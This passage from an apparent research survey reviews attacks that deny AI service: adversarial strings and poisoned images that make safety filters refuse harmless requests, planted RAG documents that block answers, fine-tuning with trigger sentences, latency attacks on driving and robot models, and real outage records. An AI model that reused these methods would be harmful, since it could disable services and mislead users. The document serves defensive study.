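Spending alarms do not interrupt work, but the bill keeps growing until somebody responds. Kelly and colleagues warn that an attacker could keep traffic low enough to look normal, or raise it so gradually that an adaptive alarm adjusts to it. An alarm is therefore most useful alongside a budget, where it gives the operator time to raise the limit for a legitimate task before the agent stops.

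It is unclear how many operators use such limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues examined the full code of 95 public MCP projects and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. But the audit did not cover hosts or the settings that operators add when they deploy an agent, and the maintainers of MCP's Python software told the researchers that the host is responsible for limiting what returns to the model.

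## Experiments on systems that refuse to answer or answer too late

An AI system can refuse to answer a harmless question, or recognise a pedestrian too late, even when its hardware is running normally and it responds to every request. An operator who monitors only uptime and error messages may miss both failures.

### Safety filters that reject harmless requests

Many AI services run a safety filter, often a separate language model that labels each request as safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Most attacks on these filters try to get harmful requests past them. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) instead made filters reject harmless requests.

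The main attack exploits prompt templates, the standard text that many chat programs keep in a settings file and add to whatever the user types. An attacker who inserts a short string into that file affects every request the user sends. The attacker might reach the file through a software flaw, or publish a malicious template for people to download.

To find a string, the researchers started with an openly harmful request that the filter was likely to reject. Their program repeatedly replaced or deleted parts of it, keeping versions that still triggered the filter but were shorter and less obviously harmful. With white-box access, the result was typically 30 to 50 characters of near-nonsense. The table shows how often these strings worked when placed at the end of a request, across several kinds of task.

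| Target | Attacker's access | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% |

Llama Guard is a family of filters with public weights. Averaged over seven versions of the white-box attack, the rejection rate rose from 76% on the first Llama Guard to 93% on the third, so newer filters were easier to trigger. Against the GPT models, the attack had to trigger the model's own trained refusals instead of a separate filter. Strings found on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o. The paper suggests that step-by-step reasoning protects GPT-4o, but this is doubtful, since GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

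An attacker who can edit a user's settings could also just break the program, but forced refusal has the advantage that the user sees a plausible safety message and may blame the question or the provider. Once someone suspects the template, they can inspect or replace it. That is a better remedy than the two technical defences tested, both designed to stop harmful requests from getting through. They weakened the attack but left the filter catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejecting more than 10% of harmless ones.

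*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trigger filters without access to the victim's computer. The attacker makes tiny changes to ordinary pictures, such as photographs of pets, and posts them online. When someone later uses one in a request to an image-editing service, the filter rejects it. The attacker cannot know what text the user will type, so the method makes the filter's internal representation of the picture resemble those of many different unsafe images. In tests with simulated users, it succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on four filters. The attacker needs white-box access to the filter. They also have to wait for people to choose the doctored pictures, so the method is better suited to causing scattered failures than to denying service to a particular victim.

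### Planted documents that block an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. If outsiders can add to the collection, as they can with product reviews or public web pages, they can also influence the answer.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single planted document can stop a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system from answering a chosen question. A business owner might plant one to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Readers can't check a refusal against other sources as they could a false answer.

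The first part of the planted document repeats the question, so that the search finds the document. The second part is a string of 50 tokens that makes the model decline to answer. To find this string, the researchers' program worked in rounds. In each round, it made about 32 variants of the string by changing one token, asked the system the question with each variant, and kept the one whose reply was most like a refusal. This took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries, which an operator might notice.

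The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights on 100 questions from each of two large collections. The attack blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered, depending on the model, the search method and the kind of refusal. The system retrieved the planted document for its target question more than 97% of the time, but never for the other test questions. The attack therefore censors particular questions, and an attacker would need many documents to disable a whole service.

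These documents worked poorly on models other than the one they were built for. On larger and commercial models of the time, they blocked answers to at most 13% of questions. Documents that the researchers built directly against commercial models blocked answers to three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), Suo, Shang and colleagues planted text containing a dangerous request so that the model would refuse the whole prompt. Their attack, MutedRAG, blocked 79% of questions on GPT-4 with one collection, but about 25% with two others. They also claim that one planted text can block several questions. This held for the first collection, where 785 texts reached 3,724 questions, but on the other two, each text reached about one question or fewer.

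*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested these attacks on nine newer models. The table gives the range of results on GPT-5.2 across three sets of questions. Before the system adds a document to its collection, the filter, Prompt-Guard, checks it for hidden instructions.

| Attack | Questions blocked without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues' attack | 19.5% to 25.2% | 4.6% to 6.5% |
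| MutedRAG | 2.0% to 5.6% | 0% to 3.1% |
| WDoS, a false safety warning with an instruction to refuse | 8.5% to 87.7% | 0% to 1.3% |
| TabooRAG, Li and colleagues' own attack | 68.5% to 94.5% | 67.8% to 76.0% |

The older attacks mostly failed on GPT-5.2, and the filter stopped nearly all of the rest. TabooRAG gets past the filter because its documents contain no instructions. Each is a realistic but invented record, such as a court order protecting someone's identity, that makes answering seem risky, so the model refuses for what looks like a good reason.

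TabooRAG also needs no access to the system under attack. The attacker develops the document on a different model, using about nine model calls and 17,000 tokens per question. The document works on other models because developers train their models to refuse for similar reasons. Documents developed on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of one set of questions. More capable models have therefore resisted gibberish and crude instructions, but they remain vulnerable to plausible false claims about what is safe to disclose.

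Defences that work against Shafran and colleagues' older documents do much less against TabooRAG's. A perplexity filter easily detects the older documents, which scored 291 on average compared with 16 for ordinary ones. TabooRAG's documents read naturally and score in the normal range. Rewording each question before the search reduced Shafran and colleagues' success rate to between 2% and 16%. After rewording, 5% to 14% of questions lost their answers, though a similar share gained one. Against TabooRAG, rewording reduced the success rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on one set of questions but made almost no difference on the other two. A fake-news detector helped on two of the three sets. Asking the model to reconsider its refusal barely helped, since the planted document gave it a reason to refuse.

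Operators can prevent some of these attacks by controlling who may add documents. A system that must use public pages could show the user the retrieved documents whenever the model declines to answer, so that the user could read the genuine ones and might spot the false one.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker with access to training data can make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (gave the finished model extra training) on just ten examples of an assistant refusing such requests. The model then refused 57.4% of harmless test requests. In a second experiment, they used 20 examples to teach it to refuse requests containing an innocuous trigger sentence, and it refused 77.8% of them. GPT-4o was much more resistant, refusing 2.3% and 12.5% in the same two tests.

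Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on all kinds of input. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* calls this indiscriminate poisoning, as opposed to poisoning that causes particular mistakes or plants a hidden trigger. An attacker might mislabel many training examples so that the model learns a false pattern.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson et al., 2008) describes an early attack in which a spam filter received messages full of ordinary words. After training on these messages as spam, the filter counted the same words as signs of spam in legitimate email. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

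Some taxonomies, such as NIST's, count poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy as an availability attack because of its effect, while others count it as an integrity attack because the method is tampering. Suppose poisoning cuts the accuracy of a hospital's image-reading model from 95% to 60%. The hospital loses the service if staff notice and switch the model off, but patients get wrong results for as long as staff keep using it, so the kind of harm depends on how soon someone detects the attack.

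A general fall in accuracy is easier to detect than a hidden trigger. Developers can test each new version on examples that the attacker could not have changed, and return to the previous version if the score drops. This works only if they have kept that version and a clean copy of the data.

### False objects that delay a driving system

If a car's camera takes ten pictures a second, the driving software has a tenth of a second to process each one before the next arrives. If it falls behind, it has to skip pictures or steer by old ones.

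A typical camera system first runs a neural network called a detector, which proposes boxes that may contain objects and gives each a confidence score. Several boxes usually surround the same car, so the software removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. Finally, a tracker matches the remaining objects to those in earlier frames and estimates how they are moving.

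False candidates can make the last two steps take much longer. In the worst case, the software compares every box with every other, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 100 times as many (499,500) for 1,000. Boxes that remain after this step give the tracker more objects to match. Trackers also commonly keep an object on their list for a few pictures after it disappears, in case something has briefly hidden it, so false objects can accumulate.

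The detector itself is harder to slow down, because it does nearly the same arithmetic for every picture. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, the Phantom Sponges researchers first tried to slow the detector and failed. They then designed a single pattern that makes the detector propose large numbers of false boxes in many different pictures. Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource-consumption attacks describes SlowLiDAR, which extends this kind of attack to laser scanners.

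In *SlowTrack*, Ma and colleagues (2024) targeted the tracker as well as the detector. They tested the attack on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in two simulated traffic scenarios. The car crashed in about 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% under earlier delay attacks. A real car might have other sensors or a separate emergency brake that would prevent some of these crashes.

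*CP-FREEZER* (2025) attacks cars that share sensor data by radio to see around obstacles. The attacker sends doctored data that makes the receiving car's software process many false objects. On a vehicle testbed, the attack increased processing time more than 90-fold, to over three seconds per frame. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 42 metres in three seconds, compared with about half a metre in the normal processing time implied by these figures. The experiment measured computing delay, not crashes, and its result applies only to cars that accept sensor data from others.

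### Robots that freeze and batteries that drain

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes altered images that make such a model stop acting and ignore later instructions. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models and four robotics benchmarks, and one image could freeze a model under many instructions. A frozen warehouse arm may only delay an order, but a robot that freezes when someone needs it to move out of the way could cause an injury.

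An attack can also make a phone or sensor unavailable by draining its battery. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* tested poisoned image-recognition models on two phone processors. On the newer one, a long run of image recognition used 16% of the battery with a clean model and up to 21% with a poisoned one. On the older processor the difference was small, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

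Even the newer phone's result is uncertain. The researchers also recorded current and voltage during the same tests. With the most strongly poisoned model, the phone drew more power but finished about 8% sooner. Multiplying average power by running time gives only about 2% more energy than with the clean model. A phone's displayed battery percentage is a rough measure, so the real increase may be well below what it suggests.

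*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, from July 2026, studies spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons communicate through brief pulses. Chips designed for these networks use very little energy when there are no pulses, so they suit small, always-on sensors. An attacker can waste energy by adding signals that cause more pulses.

Extra signals tailored to each input made the network perform 1.5 to 2.6 times as many operations, and it still gave the same answer at least 98% of the time. But a data-centre GPU took between one second and four minutes to find the signals for a single input, which is too slow to attack a live sensor.

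A fixed pattern is more practical because the attacker prepares it only once. It could reach a camera as a steady light source in the camera's field of view. The pattern increased the number of operations by only 9% to 24%, and it reduced accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, which makes the attack easier to notice. In a handwritten digit recognition task, it also delayed the network's decision by about 42 milliseconds in a 300-millisecond recording.

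The researchers estimated energy use by multiplying the number of operations by a published figure for Intel's Loihi chip. On their largest network, which recognises gestures, the tailored attack raised the energy per input from 9.0 to 22.2 millijoules. If the network accounted for all of a device's power use, the tailored attack would shorten battery life by about 60% and the fixed pattern by about 8%. If the network recognised one gesture a second for a year, the fixed pattern would waste about 7 watt-hours, less than half the capacity of the newer phone's battery. That might matter for a tiny sensor that is hard to recharge, but it would hardly matter for a phone.

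### Time budgets, candidate limits and fallback controllers

A fixed time budget stops a calculation at a deadline. If a driving system has 100 milliseconds to process each picture, it might stop removing duplicate boxes around detected objects after 80 milliseconds and use the boxes it has. This prevents delays from building up, but the result may include false objects or miss real ones. The designer has to decide how the car should respond to an incomplete result, since braking for every false object would also make the car unusable.

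Limiting the number of candidate boxes limits the work. If the software keeps only the 300 boxes with the highest scores, it needs at most 44,850 comparisons, however many boxes the attacker creates. But if 300 false boxes score higher than the box around a real pedestrian, the software discards that box and misses the pedestrian, which may be worse than a delay. Separate limits for different parts of the picture would make it harder for false boxes in the sky to displace a person on the road, though an attacker could still fill the part containing the person with false boxes.

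A fallback controller is a simpler program that takes over when the main system misses its deadline. It might bring a car to a controlled stop or make a drone hover. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and its fallback controller takes over after 0.2 seconds without a new result. The car covers about 3 metres before it starts to brake and another 16 while braking firmly, or 19 metres in total. If it started braking after three seconds instead, it would need about 58 metres to stop.

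A fallback controller works only if it doesn't depend on whatever the attacker has slowed. If it waits for the same list of detected objects as the main controller, it will be just as late, so it needs its own processing time and preferably its own sensor, such as a radar that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor that triggers the fallback needs a timer to catch late results, but it must also check whether the robot is making progress, because a frozen robot's model may keep sending "do not move" commands on time.

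Even a good fallback controller does not restore the service. An attacker who can trigger it repeatedly can keep a delivery robot parked or make a car keep stopping. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example in the fast lane of a motorway, where the fallback would need to sense and steer well enough to reach the shoulder. Each added ability makes the controller more complex and harder to test, and gives an attacker more to slow down.

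## Observation of deployed services: what has taken AI offline

When companies explain an AI service outage, they usually blame an ordinary fault, such as a bad configuration change, a broken network or too little computing capacity, and seldom an attacker. Their explanations are the best available evidence of what takes AI offline. But engineers investigate an outage mainly to restore the service, and they can often do that without learning whether anyone caused it on purpose.

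### Serious incidents at Microsoft

Ranganathan and colleagues classified 156 serious incidents that affected Microsoft's AI service between April and June 2025:

| Category | Incidents | Share | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Faulty machines, badly configured deployments |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong settings, invalid output |
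| Operations | 6 | 4% | Faulty updates, badly set alerts, uneven routing |

About 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach a particular model, so most failures made one model unavailable and left the rest of the service running. But a quarter of the incidents in April took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took more than 49 hours.

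An earlier study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), examined severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the incidents for which engineers had recorded a detailed cause, it attributed 27% to infrastructure, 25% to configuration, 22% to software bugs, 14% to customers using the service incorrectly and 13% to operators' mistakes. In half of these incidents, the main symptom was slow or degraded service.

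The two sets of percentages are hard to compare because the researchers defined their categories differently. Ranganathan and colleagues count a timeout as a cause, whereas Chen and colleagues would count it as a symptom and look for the bug or broken machine that caused it.

Chen and colleagues also found that people, not automatic monitors, reported 38% of the AI incidents, compared with 14% for Microsoft's other cloud services. They explain that many of the AI services were still in development and relied on monitors adapted from other products. In the 2025 data, monitors caught 74% of the serious incidents before customers reported them.

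Chu and colleagues (2025) studied the public outage records of eight language-model services from three providers other than Microsoft. Failures at OpenAI and Anthropic followed strong weekly and monthly cycles. These cycles would be expected if outages depend on working hours, when demand is high and engineers release updates, though an attacker might also choose busy times.

### Where an attack would appear in the records

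Neither Microsoft study has a category for attacks. If an attacker's prompts caused very long answers, engineers using Ranganathan and colleagues' scheme would probably record a timeout or resource exhaustion. Those two labels cover 69% of the inference-engine failures, or about 65 of all 156 incidents. Error codes would not help much in finding an attack among them, since 74% of all the incidents produced the same general server error.

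Some timeouts occurred only because the front end gave up on long requests too soon, so the figure of 65 does not mean that attacks were common. Microsoft changed how it kept these connections alive, for example by streaming answers as the model generated them. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Changing how connections were kept alive would have done little for a server overloaded by hostile requests.

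Another incident could have been an attack or a customer's carelessness. During a burst of traffic, some requests with unusually high values for the settings that control how a model generates its answer overwhelmed the servers. Engineers limited those settings and the rate at which each client could send requests. These limits would work in either case, so the engineers could restore the service without finding out which it was.

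Chen and colleagues describe one malicious user who got around a limit on the size of a batch sent to an image model. Engineers blocked the user and made the service enforce the limit. Separately, another user's single request used enough resources to overload the service, and engineers slowed that user down. These cases confirm that one customer can disrupt a real AI service and that at least one has deliberately broken a service's limits. But the paper doesn't give the date, duration or number of people affected for either case, and the malicious user may have wanted free images rather than an outage.

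The 2025 study may also miss the largest and smallest attacks. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and all 156 incidents in the study were rated 2 or 2.5. Either the service had no incidents rated 0 or 1 in those three months, or the researchers left them out. An attack that slowed a few customers for ten minutes would probably rank too low to be included.

### Ordinary faults that resemble attacks

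OpenAI has published explanations of several outages in 2026, and some involved floods of traffic that no attacker sent. On February 3, a configuration change disrupted logins and conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) reported that retries then put more load on other systems and slowed recovery in one region. When cloud maintenance briefly reduced database capacity the next day, OpenAI's internal services resent requests, and the extra traffic locked some users out for most of an hour.

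On February 10, ordinary demand exceeded the capacity of one group of servers running GPT-5.2. OpenAI had recently reassigned some of the group's computing resources, and its capacity had not fully recovered. Paying users saw more errors for about 105 minutes. An outsider who saw only the errors could not have told this shortage from a modest attack, because both give the servers more work than they can handle.

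Even a specific error message can be misleading. On June 2, OpenAI's coding tool Codex rejected requests as if their senders had exceeded their usage limits. OpenAI later explained that a configuration change had caused an internal service to open connections repeatedly and use up shared capacity, and the system that enforces those limits then failed. Anyone counting these messages as signs of abuse would have included customers who had done nothing wrong.

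Defences against attacks can also cause outages. On July 23, an infrastructure supplier's maintenance system mistakenly removed network routes and cut off traffic to one region. According to OpenAI, service had begun to recover when the supplier's automatic defences against distributed denial-of-service attacks activated in other regions and dropped traffic, causing a second wave of errors. The whole disruption lasted nearly seven hours. OpenAI does not explain what triggered the defences, but a sudden return of legitimate traffic can look like an attack.

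Other outages were unrelated to traffic. OpenAI reported that on March 4 an internal scheduler ran a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced the models' capacity for half an hour. In another incident, OpenAI released an incompatible configuration update that disrupted logins, conversations and image generation during two periods. A slow internal network raised error rates for two Claude models for nearly ten hours on March 26 and 27, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026).

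These explanations are fairly convincing because the repairs support them. If a service recovers when engineers undo a configuration change, the change probably caused the failure. But the companies wrote these explanations themselves, and they decide which outages to explain in detail.

### Three chatbots fail on the same morning

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages within a few hours. Each service fails fairly often, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to fail at once.

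The times and explanations below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). All times are US Pacific.

| Service | Errors began | Errors ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
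| Claude | About 6:23 am | By 9:16 am | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10:00 am | An outage at SpaceXAI's Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | About 7:43 am | By 9:55 am | A routing error, fixed at about 8:17, followed by further errors |

SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, so the fault also affected other companies that rent its machines. SpaceXAI did not name those companies or explain what went wrong in Memphis.

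Anthropic is known to be one of those partners. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that in May Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Claude's errors also began within minutes of Grok's. A shared fault in Memphis could plausibly explain both outages, but Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related to SpaceXAI's data centre.

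The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker because its errors began more than an hour later and OpenAI gave a different cause. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's public records. The public status pages of Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare had not shown a major failure that could explain all the problems either. No company has confirmed a common cause or blamed an attack.

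The public record of that day is unreliable. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. The monitor's AI-generated summary, *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), dates the outages to June 3, 2024 and mentions a possible link to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Any count of attacks or shared failures based on such entries would include their errors.

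Whatever caused the outages, they drew attention to how much infrastructure competing AI companies share. Anthropic and SpaceXAI sell rival chatbots, but a power or network failure in Memphis could interrupt both. An attacker trying to disable several services might therefore do better to target a common supplier than to attack each model separately.

Sharing a supplier creates a commercial risk too. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Musk described Anthropic's arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX might need the capacity back. If an owner took back that much capacity during a shortage, the tenant's customers could face slower service or tighter limits without any fault or attack.

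### Traffic floods that companies called attacks

ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers failed repeatedly from around midday on November 8, 2023. That evening, OpenAI attributed the failures to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" in *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023). A distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack floods a service with traffic. OpenAI declared the incident over about 25 hours after it began investigating.

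The wording does not name an attacker or even state outright that there was one. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and cited OpenAI's support for Israel, according to The Stack, but such claims are weak evidence because groups gain publicity from a famous victim. Earlier that week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that unexpectedly high demand was the cause. When ChatGPT launched, the company's engineers had made the opposite mistake, taking a rush of real users for an attack.

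DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported "large-scale malicious attacks" in January 2025, as its chatbot was becoming famous around the world. It temporarily limited new registrations, but existing users could still log in (The Record, *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*). The company did not specify the kind of attack (TechTarget, *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*), and it did not answer reporters' questions about the source of the attacks.

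DeepSeek may well have come under attack, since sudden fame attracts attackers as well as customers. But its new popularity alone could have overloaded the service, and a company has some reason to blame outsiders rather than its own planning. Limiting registrations would reduce the load in either case.

Both incidents appear to have involved conventional or unspecified methods. Neither company mentioned prompts designed to make a model reason for a long time. An attacker can take a chatbot offline without knowing how language models work, by overwhelming its gateway or login system with traffic.

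In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted more than 15,000 accounts in a coordinated campaign to "distil" the model behind ChatGPT (The News International, *ChatGPT under attack?*, 2026). Distillation means collecting a model's answers and using them to train a copy. It threatens confidentiality, not availability, but the campaign shows how many accounts a determined group can obtain.

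### Strikes on data centres

Physical attacks have caused some of the longest outages. Six months after the Iranian strikes of March 2026, Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was still effectively offline. By comparison, the outages of September 3 lasted at most about three and a half hours.

Data centres have also become targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reported that drones had hit a site in Vladimir belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company that offers search, cloud computing and AI. Damage to its sites could interrupt any of these services, but a large company may be able to keep them running by moving work elsewhere if it has spare machines and copies of the data.

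In September 2026, Russia bombed data centres in Ukraine. About 100,000 households lost their connections and companies moved data abroad (Morales, 2026, *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*). Russia said Ukrainian military intelligence had used the site, while President Zelensky said the target was ordinary life.

The confirmed loss in Ukraine was internet access, and the effect on AI is less clear. A household without a connection cannot reach a chatbot even if the model is still running in another country. A company that keeps its own model and data on site could lose both if the building is damaged.

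### Rare, unnoticed or unreported

In the laboratory, an attack costing less than a dollar made other users of a small server wait for many seconds, but there is no well-documented case of hostile prompts taking a major AI service offline. Such attacks might be rare, or operators might not notice them or might choose not to report them.

Large attacks of this kind are probably rare. The attacker makes no money from the wasted computing, and a conventional flood requires less skill and can disable more of the service. Large providers also have many servers, spare capacity and limits on each account, so an attacker would need many accounts to affect everyone. Someone who controls 15,000 accounts can make more money by using them to copy the model.

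Small attacks could easily go unnoticed. The most effective prompts look like the hard puzzles that honest customers also send. If an attack slowed one model for 20 minutes, engineers might add capacity, watch the problem disappear and record a timeout. In 48% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, engineers took no action beyond monitoring, often because the problem was temporary or fixed itself.

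OpenAI's discovery of the copying campaign suggests that a provider can link thousands of accounts by their behaviour. But a copying campaign has to collect a great many answers from the model, which gives the provider time to find a pattern, whereas an attack on availability can succeed within minutes, before anyone has compared the accounts.

Companies also have reasons to keep attacks quiet, since publicity might worry customers or encourage imitators. Microsoft's case of a malicious user became public through an academic paper that withheld the number of incidents and gave few details. The later study withheld its raw data because of confidentiality agreements. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases companies have not disclosed.

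Successful prompt-based attacks on whole services are probably rare. Users would notice a long outage, and most of the outages that companies have explained in detail had ordinary causes. It is unclear how common brief or local attacks are, because neither public status pages nor the Microsoft categories would reveal them.

Providers hold the data that could settle the question:

| Possibility | What the provider's data would show |
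|---|---|
| Attacks are rare | Overloads follow ordinary demand, and few accounts repeatedly send prompts that waste computing |
| Attacks go unnoticed | In some incidents recorded as timeouts or exhausted memory, a small group of linked accounts used much of the computing |
| Attacks go unreported | Security teams have blocked accounts for causing overloads that never appeared in public records |

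The most useful measurement would be how much computing each account used before and during an overload. Suppose the number of tokens a service generates suddenly doubles. If the increase comes from 100,000 established customers, the likely cause is a popular new feature or a busy morning. If 200 accounts created that week generate most of the extra tokens, an attack is much more likely. Investigators could then check whether those accounts sent similar prompts and whether the overload ended when the provider blocked them.

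They would also need the length of each prompt and answer, the amount of key-value cache in use and the number of requests the server evicted. A full cache with few new requests would suggest long answers, whereas a huge number of requests at the gateway would suggest a conventional flood. Even these data would not prove intent, because a badly written program can open as many sessions as many accounts normally would and repeat a request that takes a lot of compute, just as an attacker would.

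Each year, a provider could publish how many overloads it had checked for hostile use, how many it had attributed to attackers and how many it could not explain. These totals would not expose customers' prompts or the provider's defences. The sample would have to be large. If investigators checked 156 similar incidents and found no attacks, the true share could still be almost 2%, because the 95% upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of cases.

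### Switching to another provider

Users cannot prevent these outages, but they can prepare for them with failover, the automatic switch to a backup when the main service fails. For example, a company's software might send each request to Claude, then send the same request to ChatGPT if it gets an error or no answer within 30 seconds.

Failover works well if the two services fail independently. Over one 90-day period, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Anthropic reported 99.4% for its claude.ai website, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. That amounts to about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. If the failures were independent, the chance that both were down at a given moment would be:

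0.36% × 0.6% ≈ 0.002%

If the two services failed independently, their errors would be expected to overlap for less than three minutes in 90 days. On September 3 alone, they overlapped for about 93 minutes, roughly as much as independent failures would produce in eight years.

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many requests still succeeded during those 93 minutes and September 3 attracted attention because it was unusual. The overlap still shows that multiplying the two downtime figures underestimates how often both services are down at once. It doesn't prove that they share equipment, since both may be more likely to fail on busy weekday mornings. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, notes that switching models helps little when several services fail together.

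A company choosing a backup should therefore ask where it runs. Two models from different companies may depend on the same data centre, cloud supplier or network. Buying the same model through two clouds may protect better against a local power failure than using two models hosted in one building. Providers don't always disclose these arrangements, and some could end at a few months' notice, as Anthropic's lease in Memphis could.

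Switching can also overload the backup if thousands of companies have chosen the same one, because an outage at the first provider suddenly sends their traffic there. Software that retries immediately makes this worse, as OpenAI found in February. Engineers usually make programs wait longer after each failed attempt, with some random variation so that they don't all retry at once.

Failover can spread the harm when the request itself causes the failure. Suppose an attacker has planted a decoy problem in a web page, and the first model spends so long on it that the request times out. The software then sends the page to a second model, which may waste just as much time, and the user pays both providers. A limit on the total cost of a request across all attempts would limit the harm.

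The backup also has to do the job well enough. Two models may respond differently to the same instructions, and an agent halfway through a task may have files or tool connections that the second provider cannot use. A company needs to test switching providers in advance and decide which work can wait. For urgent work, it could keep a smaller open model on its own machines. This model might give worse answers, but it would keep running even if every outside provider went down, as long as the company's own power and equipment were working.

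## Statistics and hospital studies: what ransomware does to critical systems

A spare model on a company's own machines is useless if an intruder has encrypted those machines. Ransomware has hit hospitals, pipelines and airports often enough for researchers to measure some of the harm. Nearly all of that harm came from losing ordinary software, such as patient record and billing systems, so the figures are only an indirect guide to what losing an AI system would do.

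### How an attack unfolds

Ransomware is often a business with two parties. Operators write the malicious software, and affiliates pay to use it in attacks, as McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay explain in *Hacked to Pieces?*, their study of US hospitals. A typical attack has six stages:

1. The attacker gets into the network, for example with a stolen password or an email that tricks an employee.
2. They move from the first machine to others, looking for an administrator's account that controls the whole network.
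3. They copy files that the victim would not want published.
4. They delete or encrypt any backups they can reach.
5. They encrypt files on as many machines as possible.
6. They leave a note that demands payment and explains how to make contact.

The victim's systems usually keep working through the first three stages, which can last days or weeks. Staff who notice the intruder in that time may prevent the outage.

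Ransomware attackers mostly get in by familiar methods. In a survey of ransomware victims by Sophos (2026), malicious email and phishing accounted for half of attacks, stolen credentials for 23% and software flaws for 18%, down from 32% a year earlier. IBM (2026), however, found a 44% rise in attacks that began with flaws in programs exposed to the internet. Both findings can be right, because IBM counts many kinds of attack besides ransomware.

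Once inside, attackers usually go after the identity system, which stores everyone's accounts and controls who can log in where. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) reports that 87% of attacks compromised it. Semperis sells protection for these systems, so it has an interest in a high figure, but attackers have good reason to target them because whoever controls the accounts can reach almost every machine, including those that hold backups.

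### Why victims cannot unlock their own files

Ransomware combines two kinds of encryption. One is symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to lock and unlock a file. An ordinary processor can encrypt a gigabyte per second this way, fast enough to lock a terabyte in about 17 minutes. But the malicious program needs the key on the victim's machine to encrypt the files, and an investigator who found it there could unlock everything without paying the ransom.

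Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can lock data, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. An attacker can therefore put the public key in the program and keep the private key. However, public-key methods are far too slow for large files.

The program gets both advantages by encrypting each file with its own random symmetric key, then encrypting that short key with the attacker's public key. It erases the unencrypted copy of the symmetric key. The victim still has every file and every encrypted key, but cannot use any of them without the private key. If the attacker creates a new key pair for each victim, a private key that one victim buys will not help the others.

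Victims have no realistic chance of guessing the decryption keys unless the attacker has made a mistake. Some attackers do, and investigators have released free unlocking tools for several kinds of ransomware. Other victims have to rebuild from backups or pay.

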